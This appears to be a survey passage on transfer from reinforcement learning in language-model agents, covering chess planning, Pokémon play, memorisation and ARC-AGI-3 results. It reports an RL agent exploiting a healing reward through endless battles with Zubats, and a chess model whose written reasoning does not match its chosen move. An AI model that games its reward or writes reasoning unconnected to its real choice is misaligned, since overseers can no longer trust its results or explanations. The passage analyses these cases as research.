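*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a much larger model than those in the controlled studies. An AI agent built 1,827 environments for training it on tasks such as planning a trip within a budget. RL on these alone substantially improved the model on three tool-use benchmarks with environments and tools it hadn't trained on. A version trained with RL only on code and search did not improve on them. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, reports that RL on coding tasks also improved performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. The two reports don't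 directly contradict each other, because they used different models and tests, but they show that skill at coding may not carry over to every kind of tool use.

Training on more environments doesn't always help. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on up to 200 environments that it saw as images. On single-turn tasks in environments left out of training, it scored 13.8 before RL, 17.6 after training on all 200, and 21.0 after training on 30 chosen to cover many abilities without conflicting. On multi-turn tasks, the scores were 9.5, 8.3 and 12.2. The researchers kept the computing budget fixed, so the model had less practice in each of the 200 environments, which may explain part of the difference. But training on 30 environments picked at random did about as badly as training on all 200, so the choice of environments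 mattered too.

A larger model might also improve by learning useful facts during RL. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) excludes this explanation by training search agents in fictional worlds generated by fixed rules. The agents got better at searching for real information, and facts about invented worlds can't have helped them. They must have learned something about how to search, or at least how to use the tools and format their answers.

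Shen and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on three families of generated problems, and it improved on all eight families they had left out. Its average score on five families, including some it had trained on, rose from 0.204 to 0.815, on a scale where 0 is a simple default strategy and 1 is the best possible result. It gained only 2.84 points on an outside test of calling software functions. Much of what the model learned probably depended on features the generated environments shared.

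The largest model in these studies is Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained it on 1,700 programming tasks built by their employer, Surge AI. It improved on all six outside benchmarks, including two that used a harness it had never trained with. On one of those, Terminal-Bench 2.1, its score rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. The other tests whether a model can build complete software systems, which can take hours. The model solved one of its 20 tasks before the training and five after.

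Before training, the model's typical failed attempt on one benchmark still passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. After training, the model was better at meeting every requirement and checking its own work. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it learned how to finish tasks rather than more about programming. If so, the same habits should help outside programming. The researchers did not test this model on other kinds of work, but their group's earlier research offers some support for transfer in the opposite direction. Training a model on office work, with no programming tasks, raised its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, from 20.5% to 26.3%.

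## Does planning have to be added as explicit search?

An agent that can't take back its moves does better if it works out their consequences first. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, distinguish two ways for a language model to plan. In external planning, a separate program searches through possible moves and calls the model to propose moves and judge positions. In internal planning, the model writes out possible moves and their consequences in its own reasoning.

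A search program is part of the harness, so it raises the score without the model learning anything. If RL taught a model to plan in its own reasoning, the model might transfer that skill to games that have no search program.

### Searching a game tree

Suppose four counters lie on a table. Two players take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The player to move can look ahead as follows.

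1. Taking two leaves two. The opponent takes both and wins.
2. Taking one leaves three. If the opponent then takes one, the player takes the last two. If the opponent takes two, the player takes the last one. The player wins either way.

Minimax search judges each move by the opponent's best reply, so one strong reply is enough to reject a move. In chess the tree of possible moves is far too large to search completely, so a program has to ignore most moves and stop searching before the end of the game.

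AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, used a neural network for both purposes. For any position, the network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then runs many simulations from the current position. At each step, a simulation follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

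$Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations that tried move $a$ in position $s$, and $P$ is the network's probability for that move. $N(s)$ counts the simulations that have reached the position, including the current one, and $N(s,a)$ counts those that have already tried the move. The constant $c$ controls how much the search explores.

Suppose the network misjudges the four counters and assigns a probability of 0.8 to taking two and 0.2 to taking one. A win counts as +1, a loss as −1, and $c$ is 1. The first simulation takes two, and the network wrongly rates the resulting position at +0.2. The second takes two again, looks one move further, finds that the opponent wins and records −1. The average for taking two is now −0.4. In the third simulation, the formula gives about 0.06 for taking two and 0.35 for taking one, so the search switches to taking one, the right move.

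AlphaZero also learned from its searches. Its network learned to predict which moves the search favoured and who would win the game, and these improved predictions then guided later searches. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. DeepMind still had to supply the rules of each game.

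### Search around the model, and search in its text

Schultz and colleagues tried both kinds of planning with one 2.7-billion-parameter network. It had the design of a Gemini language model, but they trained it only on game records in text form. It learned to list the legal moves, estimate each move's chance of winning, and write out the next position. A search could therefore use the network both to apply the rules and to evaluate moves, except in Hex, a game about connecting two sides of a board, where a conventional program supplied the rules.

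The table gives Elo ratings. A player rated $d$ above its opponent is expected to score a fraction $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of the points in a match. Ratings are comparable only within a column. A rating of zero is the strength of a basic tree search that finishes games with random moves instead of using a network. Chess960 is chess with a shuffled starting position.

| Search | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
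|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,367 | 1,278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 simulations | 1,435 | 1,377 | 342 | 884 |
| 500 simulations | 1,592 | 1,506 | 445 | 1,048 |
| 1,000 simulations | 1,633 | 1,561 | 499 | not reported |
| 2,000 simulations | 1,707 | 1,602 | not reported | not reported |

Search with 2,000 simulations raised the network's chess rating by 340 Elo points, which predicts a score of 88% against the same network without search. The gains in Connect Four and Hex are probably a little smaller than they look, because the versions without search used a cruder way of comparing moves, which lowered the rating by 50 points in chess.

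For internal planning, the researchers fine-tuned the same network on search trees written out as text. It could then write a tree and pick a move in a single response, and it played better chess when asked for a larger tree. So a network can learn to search in its own output, but this one learned by imitating trees that the researchers had built with Stockfish's evaluations. Whether RL could teach the same thing remains open.

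### Chess players that reason before they move

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, used GRPO to train three general language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 chess puzzle positions. When only the best move earned a reward, two of the three models failed completely. Partial credit for decent moves, based on a chess network's estimate of the chance of winning, generally worked better. Even so, every model stopped improving once it solved 25–30% of puzzles, while a chess network rated 1800 solves 66.5%.

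Hwang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the models having learned too little chess in pretraining for RL to build on. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 before RL didn't raise the plateau. Before any chess training, none of the models could write the position that results from a few given moves. When asked which of two moves was better, the instruction-tuned versions were right 52–54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This evidence is suggestive, but the researchers didn't test whether giving a model more chess knowledge would change the plateau.

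Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did vary that knowledge in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, taught them to write out possible lines of play before moving, and then trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO, an RL algorithm. The better a model predicted human games after pretraining, the more puzzles it solved after RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also tended to improve faster during RL. Both results fit Hwang and colleagues' explanation.

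RL mostly improved which moves these models considered. Their searches covered more and better alternatives, but they looked hardly any further ahead and still struggled with lines of more than five moves. On hard puzzles, RL did more than sharpen the model's existing preferences, since it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves the model already preferred.

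The supervised data used before RL matters too. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different kinds of chess data, then gave them the same RL. One mixture centred on single best moves and another on best lines. A best line has four to six moves by alternating players and an estimate of how the position would change. In the table, move quality runs from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best. Another language model scored the reasoning out of 10 for effectiveness, efficiency and whether it matched the chosen move.

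| Main supervised data | Legal moves after RL | Move quality after RL | Reasoning before RL | Reasoning after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves | 98% | 0.82 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Best lines | 93% | 0.75 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Best moves, then best lines | 98% | 0.83 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The copy trained mainly on best moves played well, but its reasoning often had little to do with the move it chose. In one example it discussed moving the king and the rooks, then moved a pawn. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that such a model may already have chosen a move and be writing reasoning to justify it. If so, RL can make a model a better player without making it plan in its written reasoning, and a higher rating is poor evidence of internal planning. The reasoning scores are rough, however, because the judge's assessments of faithfulness agreed only moderately with the researchers' own.

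In smaller runs with equal amounts of data, written-out searches did worst of the six single types of training data the researchers compared. After RL, the copy trained on searches made legal moves 67% of the time, against 93% for the copy trained on best moves. The search text was mostly stock phrases, and a small test model soon predicted 71% of its tokens almost with certainty, so there was little chess left to learn from it. By contrast, Schultz and colleagues' search trees used a compact notation, and their network already played strong chess.

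General models have since played well above Hwang and colleagues' plateau. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates ratings of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the scale of the chess site Lichess, where the median FIDE Master has 2470. These models reason at length before each move, but we can't tell from the ratings how much of their strength comes from planning and how much from chess in their training data.

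Bhaskar and colleagues' model, QUEEN, has about 4 billion parameters and reached a rating of 2697. It joins a small language model to Leela, an existing chess network. In each round of training, the model explained the positions after three candidate moves, and another language model merged the explanations into an account of the original position. The researchers filtered out bad moves with the chess engine Stockfish, then fine-tuned the model on the rest. Seven rounds added 915 points. As with AlphaZero, search during training improved the player's first judgement, and QUEEN needs no search program when it plays. However, its knowledge of chess came largely from elsewhere. Before those rounds, the model was already rated 1782 with Leela, while a version without Leela was rated only 514.

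### Search and RL in Pokémon battles

In chess both players see the whole board. In a competitive Pokémon battle, each player has a team of six creatures, knows only part of the other team, and chooses an attack or a substitution at the same time as the opponent. Karten, Nguyen and Jin (2025), in *PokéChamp*, put a language model inside a minimax search for these battles, without training the model. Each turn works like this:

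1. The model proposes a few actions, and simple programs add some of their own.
2. The model predicts the opponent's likely actions.
3. A simulator works out what would happen, using statistics from past battles to fill in hidden details.
4. After a set number of turns, the model scores each resulting position.

The program then picks the action with the best outcome against the most damaging of the predicted replies. For a search one turn deep, this is

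$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \min_b \mathbb{E}\,[V(x')]$$

where $a$ is the player's action, $b$ the opponent's, $x'$ the resulting position and $V$ the model's score for it.

With GPT-4o, PokéChamp beat the rule-based bot Abyssal in 84% of battles. PokéLLMon, an earlier harness without this search, won 40% with the same model. PokéChamp running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat PokéLLMon running GPT-4o in 64% of battles. Most of this strength therefore came from the harness. Some of it didn't require a language model, since a bot that only calculated one turn ahead won 44% of battles against Abyssal.

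PokéChamp lost about a third of its online games against people by running out of time and won 76% of the others. Players who knew what they were facing learned to exploit its tendency to switch Pokémon too often.

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pokémon competition with more than 100 teams and two tracks, one for battles and one for finishing the story game quickly. Specialist systems took the top places in the battling track. FoulPlay won under the newest rules, taking its final 50–14. It used Monte Carlo tree search with a custom scoring function and looked ten or more turns ahead in promising lines of play. PA-Agent, a network that chose its moves directly without search, won under the oldest rules. It was trained by RL on records of human battles and then increasingly on battles between AI agents. With enough practice at one game, then, a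 system can play strongly without explicit search or written reasoning.

The contest was somewhat unfair to language models. They often lost by running out of time, or switched to a simpler method when time was short. The organisers have since added a leaderboard with a much longer time limit. The organisers had also released strong RL agents, and 13 of the 16 qualifying entries were based on them.

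### Strength in one game and transfer to another

Monte Carlo tree search carries over easily between games, working in much the same way in chess, Hex and Pokémon, but the parts it relies on do not. Each game needs its own rules or simulator, and something that can propose moves and judge positions. Schultz and colleagues used a different engine to label the training data for each of chess, Connect Four and Hex. Their network was trained on all four games in the study, so its results don't show whether learning chess helped it play Hex. Karten and colleagues say PokéChamp's framework suits two-player games in general, but they tested it only on Pokémon. A general model might supply the missing parts for a new game, or even write the planner, as GPT-6 Astra has done.

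A model that plans internally could apply that planning to other tasks, but these studies trained and tested it only on chess. Even within chess, Dionisopoulos and colleagues' best model was slightly better than OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b at ordinary positions but far worse at unusual ones. It chose the best of five moves 62% of the time, against 57% for gpt-oss-120b. On checkmate problems with unusual sets of pieces, which were not part of its RL, it scored 14.8%, up from 10.7% before RL, while gpt-oss-120b scored 78.3%.

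Results across models also suggest that skill at one kind of task doesn't reliably predict skill at another. The PokéAgent organisers compared 16 language models' battling scores with their scores on 49 standard benchmarks. The correlations averaged 0.45 in absolute value, and the highest was 0.77. The organisers call battling "nearly orthogonal" to the other tests, which seems too strong for a correlation of 0.77, but a high score in mathematics or coding doesn't guarantee good play.

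Researchers could test whether written planning transfers much as they could test Yao's view. They would train two copies of a model on chess, let only one write out its search, and then have both play Hex. None of these studies made that comparison, so the argument that either form of planning transfers between games is based on how general the methods look rather than on a measured gain.

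## What do the Pokémon runs show?

In early 2025 a language model playing Pokémon Red got stuck around the third of the game's eight gyms. By June 2026 another had finished a remake of the game using only screenshots. Nobody has shown that developers trained these models to play Pokémon, so skills from other training could have carried over to a long and varied game. The models could also have followed guides in their pretraining data.

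### What the game demands

Pokémon Red and Blue are nearly identical Game Boy games from 1996. The player explores a region on foot, catches creatures and trains them for turn-based battles. To finish the game, the player must beat eight gym leaders, stop a criminal gang, win six battles against a rival, and then defeat four final opponents and the champion. *The Environment* (2025), part of an online account of training an RL agent on Red, gives an average of 25 hours for a first playthrough.

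Getting past many obstacles depends on things the player did much earlier. For example, a small tree blocks the way to the third gym. To remove it, the player has to earn a ticket for a ship, beat the rival on board, get the move Cut from the captain, teach it to a Pokémon that can learn it, and use it from a menu while facing the tree. Nothing before that point requires such a move. The player can also get permanently stuck, for example by running out of money before reaching an area that charges for entry.

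About half of the objectives involve battles, but *Pokémon Battling*, from the same account, explains that a player who keeps gaining levels and trying again will eventually win almost all of them. Finishing the game is therefore better evidence of exploration, memory and persistence than of the tactical skill that competitive battles test.

### A network that learned one game

In 2025 a group that included David Rubinstein used PPO to train a network that could finish Pokémon Red. *RL Algorithm and Policy* gives its size as about 5 million parameters, tiny compared with a language model. Its input included the screen, a record of where it had been, and many facts read directly from the game's memory, such as the number of the current map, the items in the player's bag and an array of 2,560 flags for story events.

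Since random button presses would never finish the game, developers of such agents use reward shaping, which means rewarding steps that tend to lead to the goal. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact rewards for a simpler agent that they trained on roughly the first 20% of the game:

$$R = R_{\text{event}} + R_{\text{nav}} + R_{\text{heal}} + R_{\text{lvl}}$$

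The agent earned 2 points for each event, such as beating a trainer, and 0.005 for each new tile it stepped on, so 400 new tiles were worth one event. Restoring a Pokémon from no health to full health earned 2.5 points. Each level gained earned 0.5 points until the team's levels added up to 22, and 0.125 points after that.

With these rewards, the agent reached the second gym's city in 85% of test episodes but beat the gym leader there in only 27%. It took about 25,000 steps to reach the city, compared with 11,000 for skilled human players. Its performance depended heavily on the balance between rewards. Without the reward for new tiles, it achieved none of the milestones. When that reward was ten times larger, it spent nearly all its time exploring and beat the first gym leader in only 4% of episodes.

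Agents that started with Bulbasaur exploited the healing reward by fighting wild Zubats. Each creature drained health from the other, so the battles rarely ended and the agents kept earning points for healing. These agents healed an average of 399 times per episode and never reached the second gym's city. Without the healing reward, 26% reached it.

Discounting also explains why the agent, when it could pick its first creature, consistently took Charmander, which is a poor choice against the first gym leader but takes one or two fewer button presses to reach. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.997, each extra press reduces the points for picking a creature by 0.3%. The gym leader is more than 3,000 steps away, and a reward that far off counts for $0.997^{3000}$, or about 0.01%, of its full value, so the agent has almost no incentive to choose a creature for that battle.

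The agent that finished the whole game needed more help. Its developers started it after the opening errand and wrote scripts that gave it unlimited money, threw away surplus items, solved the boulder puzzles, and handled several moves and items needed to open new areas. Some of its rewards also depended on the developers' knowledge of the game. The final section of their account, *Results*, reports wins with each script switched off individually, but no stable run with all of them off. Training an agent on this game was still difficult in 2026. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) targets only the opening tasks, up to the first rival battle, and much of its system exists to stop the agent from going in circles or repeatedly opening menus.

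These agents would probably need retraining to play a different game. A map number or event flag from Red would mean something else, or nothing, in another game. Pleines and colleagues did not test generalisation even within Red, and their agents always started from the same saved position. The same method can be used to train agents for other games, as it was for different Atari games.

### From getting stuck to finishing

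A language model can start a different game without any change to its parameters, because it can read the screen and already knows what a menu or a shop is. The Claude, Gemini and GPT models have between them played Red, Blue, Crystal, Emerald and FireRed. These are the best-known runs:

| Model | Game | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | From February 2025 | Stuck around the third gym after about 35,000 actions |
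| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | May 2025 | Finished in 813 hours, and in 406.5 on a second run |
| GPT-5 | Red | August 2025 | Finished in 6,470 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | May 2026 | Finished |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | June 2026 | Finished using only screenshots |

Anthropic, which develops Claude, showed the first of these on a public livestream. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a navigation tool, text read from the game's memory, and an overlay to help it make sense of the screen. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* (2026) reports that the model still had to work out its position again after every move and couldn't tell when it had walked into a tree.

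Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google, got further with a stronger harness, which included a map of explored areas and separate agents for finding paths and solving boulder puzzles. Joel Zhang, an independent engineer, built the harness and intervened lightly during the run, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* (2025). The second run took half as long as the first, but PC Gamer reports that Zhang adjusted the set-up between them, so the shorter time doesn't show that the model had improved.

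TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* (2025) compares GPT-5's 6,470 steps with 18,184 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. That comparison is informative only if both runs used the same harness and counted steps the same way. Comparisons across developers are even less informative, because one harness counts a single button press as a step, another counts a whole sequence of presses, and Gemini's results are in hours. Karten and colleagues say there was no way to tell whether a 173-hour completion by Gemini 3 Pro was better than Claude Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road, the last cave in the game.

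The later Claude runs on Red show how hard it is to explain even a single success. Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building, mostly because it ignored a key on the floor. Opus 4.6 got to Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, then spent months failing to push boulders onto switches. Viewers disagreed about whether it couldn't see the switches or mistook them for decoration. Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished the game.

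Opus 4.7 had better vision than earlier models, but its harness had also improved. The developer had added tools for zooming in and storing screenshots, and let the model send longer sequences of button presses in one step. The developer had also removed some help, including a second model that criticised the first one's play. Opus 4.7 was also lucky never to have a Pokémon that knew Dig. Earlier Claude models had used that move to leave caves when they got confused, which reset the puzzles inside. No one has run the older models with the newer harness, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

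In 2026 an enthusiast had OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra play Portal, a 3D puzzle game, and the model completed it in about 24 hours with 3,336 tool calls, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. Notebookcheck explains that the harness froze the game whenever the model was reasoning, so the model didn't have to react in real time. Portal came out in 2007 and has plenty of guides, so, as with Pokémon, the model may have relied on memorised solutions.

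### Separating the harness from the model

The speedrunning track of the PokéAgent Challenge was an attempt to make such runs comparable. Every player had to complete the opening of Pokémon Emerald as fast as possible. The route has 15 milestones and ends with the first gym leader. This route is only a small part of the game, but it takes a language model thousands of reasoning steps.

Karten and colleagues describe each system by five features:

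- *State representation:* what the model receives about the game, such as a screenshot or a list of its creatures.
- *Tools:* what it can call on, such as a program that finds a path across the map.
- *Memory:* what it keeps from earlier in the run.
- *Feedback:* how it learns whether its actions worked.
- *Fine-tuning:* whether anyone has trained the model further for the task.

The last changes the model's parameters, so under the definition used here it belongs to the model, not the harness. Writing down the five features lets researchers change either the model or the harness while holding the other fixed.

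The organisers gave five models the same harness, which had pathfinding, stored knowledge, and separate agents for battles, puzzles and checking whether an objective was complete. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also finished, but took between about 6 and 21 hours. So the model matters a good deal when the harness stays the same.

| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
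| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winning entry | 40:13 |
| Average human player | 1:22:05 |
| Best language-model entry | 1:29:17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, organisers' harness | about 2:24:00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, organisers' harness | 6:25:00 to 20:45:00 |

The harness mattered even more. Without one, leading models completed effectively 0% of the route. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed, or got stuck in dialogue loops. Models that succeeded in the organisers' harness also did badly in harnesses built for coding, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. There, they often misjudged how far they had got in the story, then pursued the wrong objective. Being able to keep track of a software project evidently isn't enough to keep track of a game, at least with the same memory tools.

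The times also depend on how quickly a system chooses each action, because the game keeps running in the meantime. The entry that used the fewest actions, 649, came fifth by time. Heatz used 1,608 actions but chose each one much faster. Its designers had a language model divide the route into subgoals and write a script for each, trained a small network to imitate the scripts, and improved the network with RL. The second-placed team used RL without a language model. Both results favour specialist training over general models when speed counts, as expected, since the specialists had practised the route.

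### What changed in June 2026

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had played FireRed, the 2004 remake of Red, from start to finish with a "minimal, vision-only harness". The model had no map, navigation aid or extra information from the game's memory, whereas earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with helpful tools. In March 2026, Karten and colleagues had concluded that a harness with modules for perception, memory, planning and action was "a prerequisite for any progress", but by June this was no longer true in general.

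That is a large change in a short time. Much of the earlier scaffolding existed because models couldn't reliably tell a path from a wall, and a model that can finish the game without it must either see far better or recover from mistakes far better. But Anthropic published no step count, cost, number of attempts or code. The model must also have had some way to remember what it had done, since a complete playthrough is too long for the context of any current model. So the result shows that Fable 5 can finish the game without maps and pathfinding, but not without any harness at all. The game also wasn't Emerald, and nobody has run Fable 5 on the PokéAgent route under the same conditions.

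Qingze Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, tested the claim independently. Hu, a Pokémon fan who had already built a simple harness, wrote one of about 800 lines. Each turn went as follows:

1. The harness gave Fable 5 one screenshot and the model's own notes.
2. The model chose a short sequence of buttons to press, or rewrote its notes.
3. The harness waited until the picture stopped changing, then took the next screenshot.

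Every 20 turns, the model wrote a summary that replaced the history of its recent turns, including the images. It had no other memory. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, which presumably made the text harder to read.

Fable 5 beat the first gym leader after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. When the run reached its limit of 2,000 turns, the model had three Pokémon and had started on the road to the next city. Hu estimates that a person takes 2.5 to 3 hours to get this far. At the model's pace, the whole game would take 17,000 to 20,000 turns, though later areas are harder and earlier Claude models lost most of their time there.

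This is good evidence that Fable 5 can play the start of the game from screenshots, but it is a single run and doesn't verify the full playthrough. The game probably waited for the model to act, unlike in the PokéAgent track. Hu writes that it kept running while the model computed its next action, which would have made the test harder. According to the prompt, however, the game advances only when the model acts, and the in-game clock moved by about 19 minutes in a session of almost seven hours.

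### Playing from memory

Hu then read the model's reasoning and found that the model often described events before they happened. At turn 78, it wrote in its notes that its rival would choose Charmander and start a battle, and it also planned to fetch "Oak's Parcel". That item's name first appeared in the game at turn 219, so the model can't have read it from the screen. Much later, the model identified an ordinary opponent from his opening line and tried to recall which creatures he used.

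The prompt told the model, in capital letters, not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. Hu argues that no instruction could remove this knowledge, since a model uses what it learned in training whenever it recognises anything on the screen. So a harness can restrict what a model sees without making the game unfamiliar. On the scale of four distances, a famous Pokémon game may hardly be a new task, even for a model that has had no RL on it.

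Other models rely on memory too. Gemini had memorised that a tree on the east side of one city hides the way forward, which helped it get past a place where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble. Memory also misled Gemini during its first run on Blue. PC Gamer reports that it kept trying to find an item called Tea, which exists in the remake but not in the original, so a model that relied only on what it saw wouldn't have looked for it.

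But memorised guides don't fully explain how well the models play. Guides to Pokémon Red had been on the internet for decades before Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck, and Opus 4.6 knew the overall plot but still couldn't solve the boulder puzzles. Emerald is also well documented, yet leading models without a harness made almost no progress in it. A guide describes where to go next but not which button to press on a given screen. The improvement from 2025 to 2026 must therefore come partly from better vision, notes or recovery from mistakes, although newer models may also recall the guides more precisely.

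Hu tried to separate the two by running the same model and harness on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal. Fable 5 never got beyond the game's first road in 763 turns, which included several restarts. In FireRed, it had delivered the parcel by turn 278. Hu attributes the difference to memory, because the model recalled FireRed in much more detail than Crystal.

That conclusion seems too strong. In Crystal the model knew that it had to go west and had worked out that it could cross the ledges on the road in only one direction, but it failed to find the gap that would let it through. More knowledge of the plot wouldn't have helped, although a detailed memory of the map might have. The restarts also meant that no single attempt was as long as the full FireRed run. The comparison suggests that recall makes a difference, but the road may have been harder to read.

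### A game without a guide

For a clearer test, *The Brave Wanderer* (Hu, 2026) used a game that the model couldn't have read about. This was the Chinese translation of a fan-made game from January 2026, *Pokémon Edición Team Rocket*, in which the player joins the criminal gang instead of fighting it. Hu kept the model, harness and 2,000-turn limit the same. Each column below describes one run.

| Measure | FireRed | Fan-made game |
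|---|---|---|
| Progress | First gym leader beaten | Middle of the first mission |
| Estimated human time for that progress | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Tokens written per turn | 257 | 461 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |

Hu estimates that the model made about a third as much progress in the fan-made game as in FireRed, while writing 80% more tokens. Hu also compares the share of the whole story completed, about 10% in FireRed and 1% in the fan-made game, but that tenfold gap is mostly because the fan-made game is much longer. The threefold difference is the fairer measure, though it still relies on rough guesses about how long a person would take.

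Without a guide, the model still caught creatures, won battles, and kept a list of dead ends. After losing to another recruit, it wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its team and won. Its main problem was finding its way around. At turn 456 it walked past a building where players heal their creatures. At turn 1,570 another character sent it to that building, but it went back to the gang's base instead. Near the end of the run, it was still guessing where the building was, and had begun to invent a written notation for maps.

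These failures fit the idea that the model relied on a guide for much of its navigation in FireRed. But the test changes the map as well as the model's knowledge of it. The mission takes place in a warehouse that Hu describes as a much nastier maze than anything at the start of FireRed, and a person would probably get lost there more often too. Hu acknowledges this and doesn't present the comparison as a controlled experiment.

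The game was also not completely unfamiliar. It uses FireRed's engine, so the menus, battles and art style were much the same, and the gang's base is a building from the original game. The model's output even included the detail that the original building had doors with passwords. The test is therefore closer to the second distance, a familiar game with changes, than to a new kind of game. Some information about the fan-made game may also have been in the training data, though a detailed guide is unlikely because the game was released recently.

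Hu raises the possibility that Anthropic trained its models specifically on Pokémon, since the company had used the game as a public demonstration for over a year. There is no direct evidence of this. When Hu ran a local Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on FireRed, it mixed up starting creatures from two other games, while Fable 5 got small details right. But Fable 5 is much larger, and larger models generally retain more of their pretraining text. Hu proposes giving several companies' models the same quiz on obscure facts about FireRed. If they all did well, ordinary pretraining would be the likelier explanation.

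Hu goes further and claims that whatever special training Fable 5 had, none of it transfers to an unseen game. The run can't show that, because Hu had no copy of the model without that training for comparison, and one might have done much worse. For the same reason, none of these runs can isolate the effect of RL.

Hu's next planned experiment would test more clearly whether a model relies on memorisation. It would rearrange the places in official FireRed so that the screen looks familiar but the remembered route is wrong, similar to changing the value of a king in GeneralPoints. A model that navigates mainly by sight should do almost as well as before, while one that follows a memorised route should keep heading for cities that are no longer there. The rearranged map could also be harder, so people who have never played FireRed would need to try both versions to compare their difficulty.

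## Can general models play games they were not trained on?

Even if someone rearranged the map of a famous game, as Hu proposes, the model would still know its characters, menus and battle rules. A cleaner test needs games that nobody has written about. The ARC Prize Foundation set up a studio to make such games for its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported launch scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for frontier AI. By November the leading models were scoring above 97%.

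### Games without instructions

The Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 hand-made games. Anyone can play 25 of them. The Foundation keeps 55 for testing commercial models and another 55, with tighter security, for a public contest. On each turn the player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours, then presses one of a few keys or clicks a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green meaning "go". The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

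The designers also tried to make each game different from the rest. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. That puts them at the third of the four distances or beyond, unless the developer has trained its model on many similar games.

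Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If that number is $h$ and the model uses $a$ actions, the model's score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes 100 actions on a level where people take 10 scores $0.1^2$, or 1%. One that takes 20 actions scores 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A model that completes only the first three at the human pace gets 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as people on each of those levels, it gets 10%. Squaring the ratio makes progress look more sudden than it is, because a model that cuts its actions from ten times the human number to twice the human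 number multiplies its score by 25.

A score of 100% means finishing every level about as efficiently as the people who managed to finish that level. Many testers didn't finish, and OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Testers earned a bonus for each game they solved, not for using few actions, so the baseline may be easier to beat than it sounds.

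### From below 1% to almost 100%

These are percentage scores on the 55 semi-private games, except where marked.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | not reported |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 (public games) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |

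Several models have since reached or come close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* leaderboard lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. It doesn't separate the two harnesses, and it lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so these scores are comparable with Astra's 99.9% rather than its 62.7%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the more helpful harness to reach 100%.

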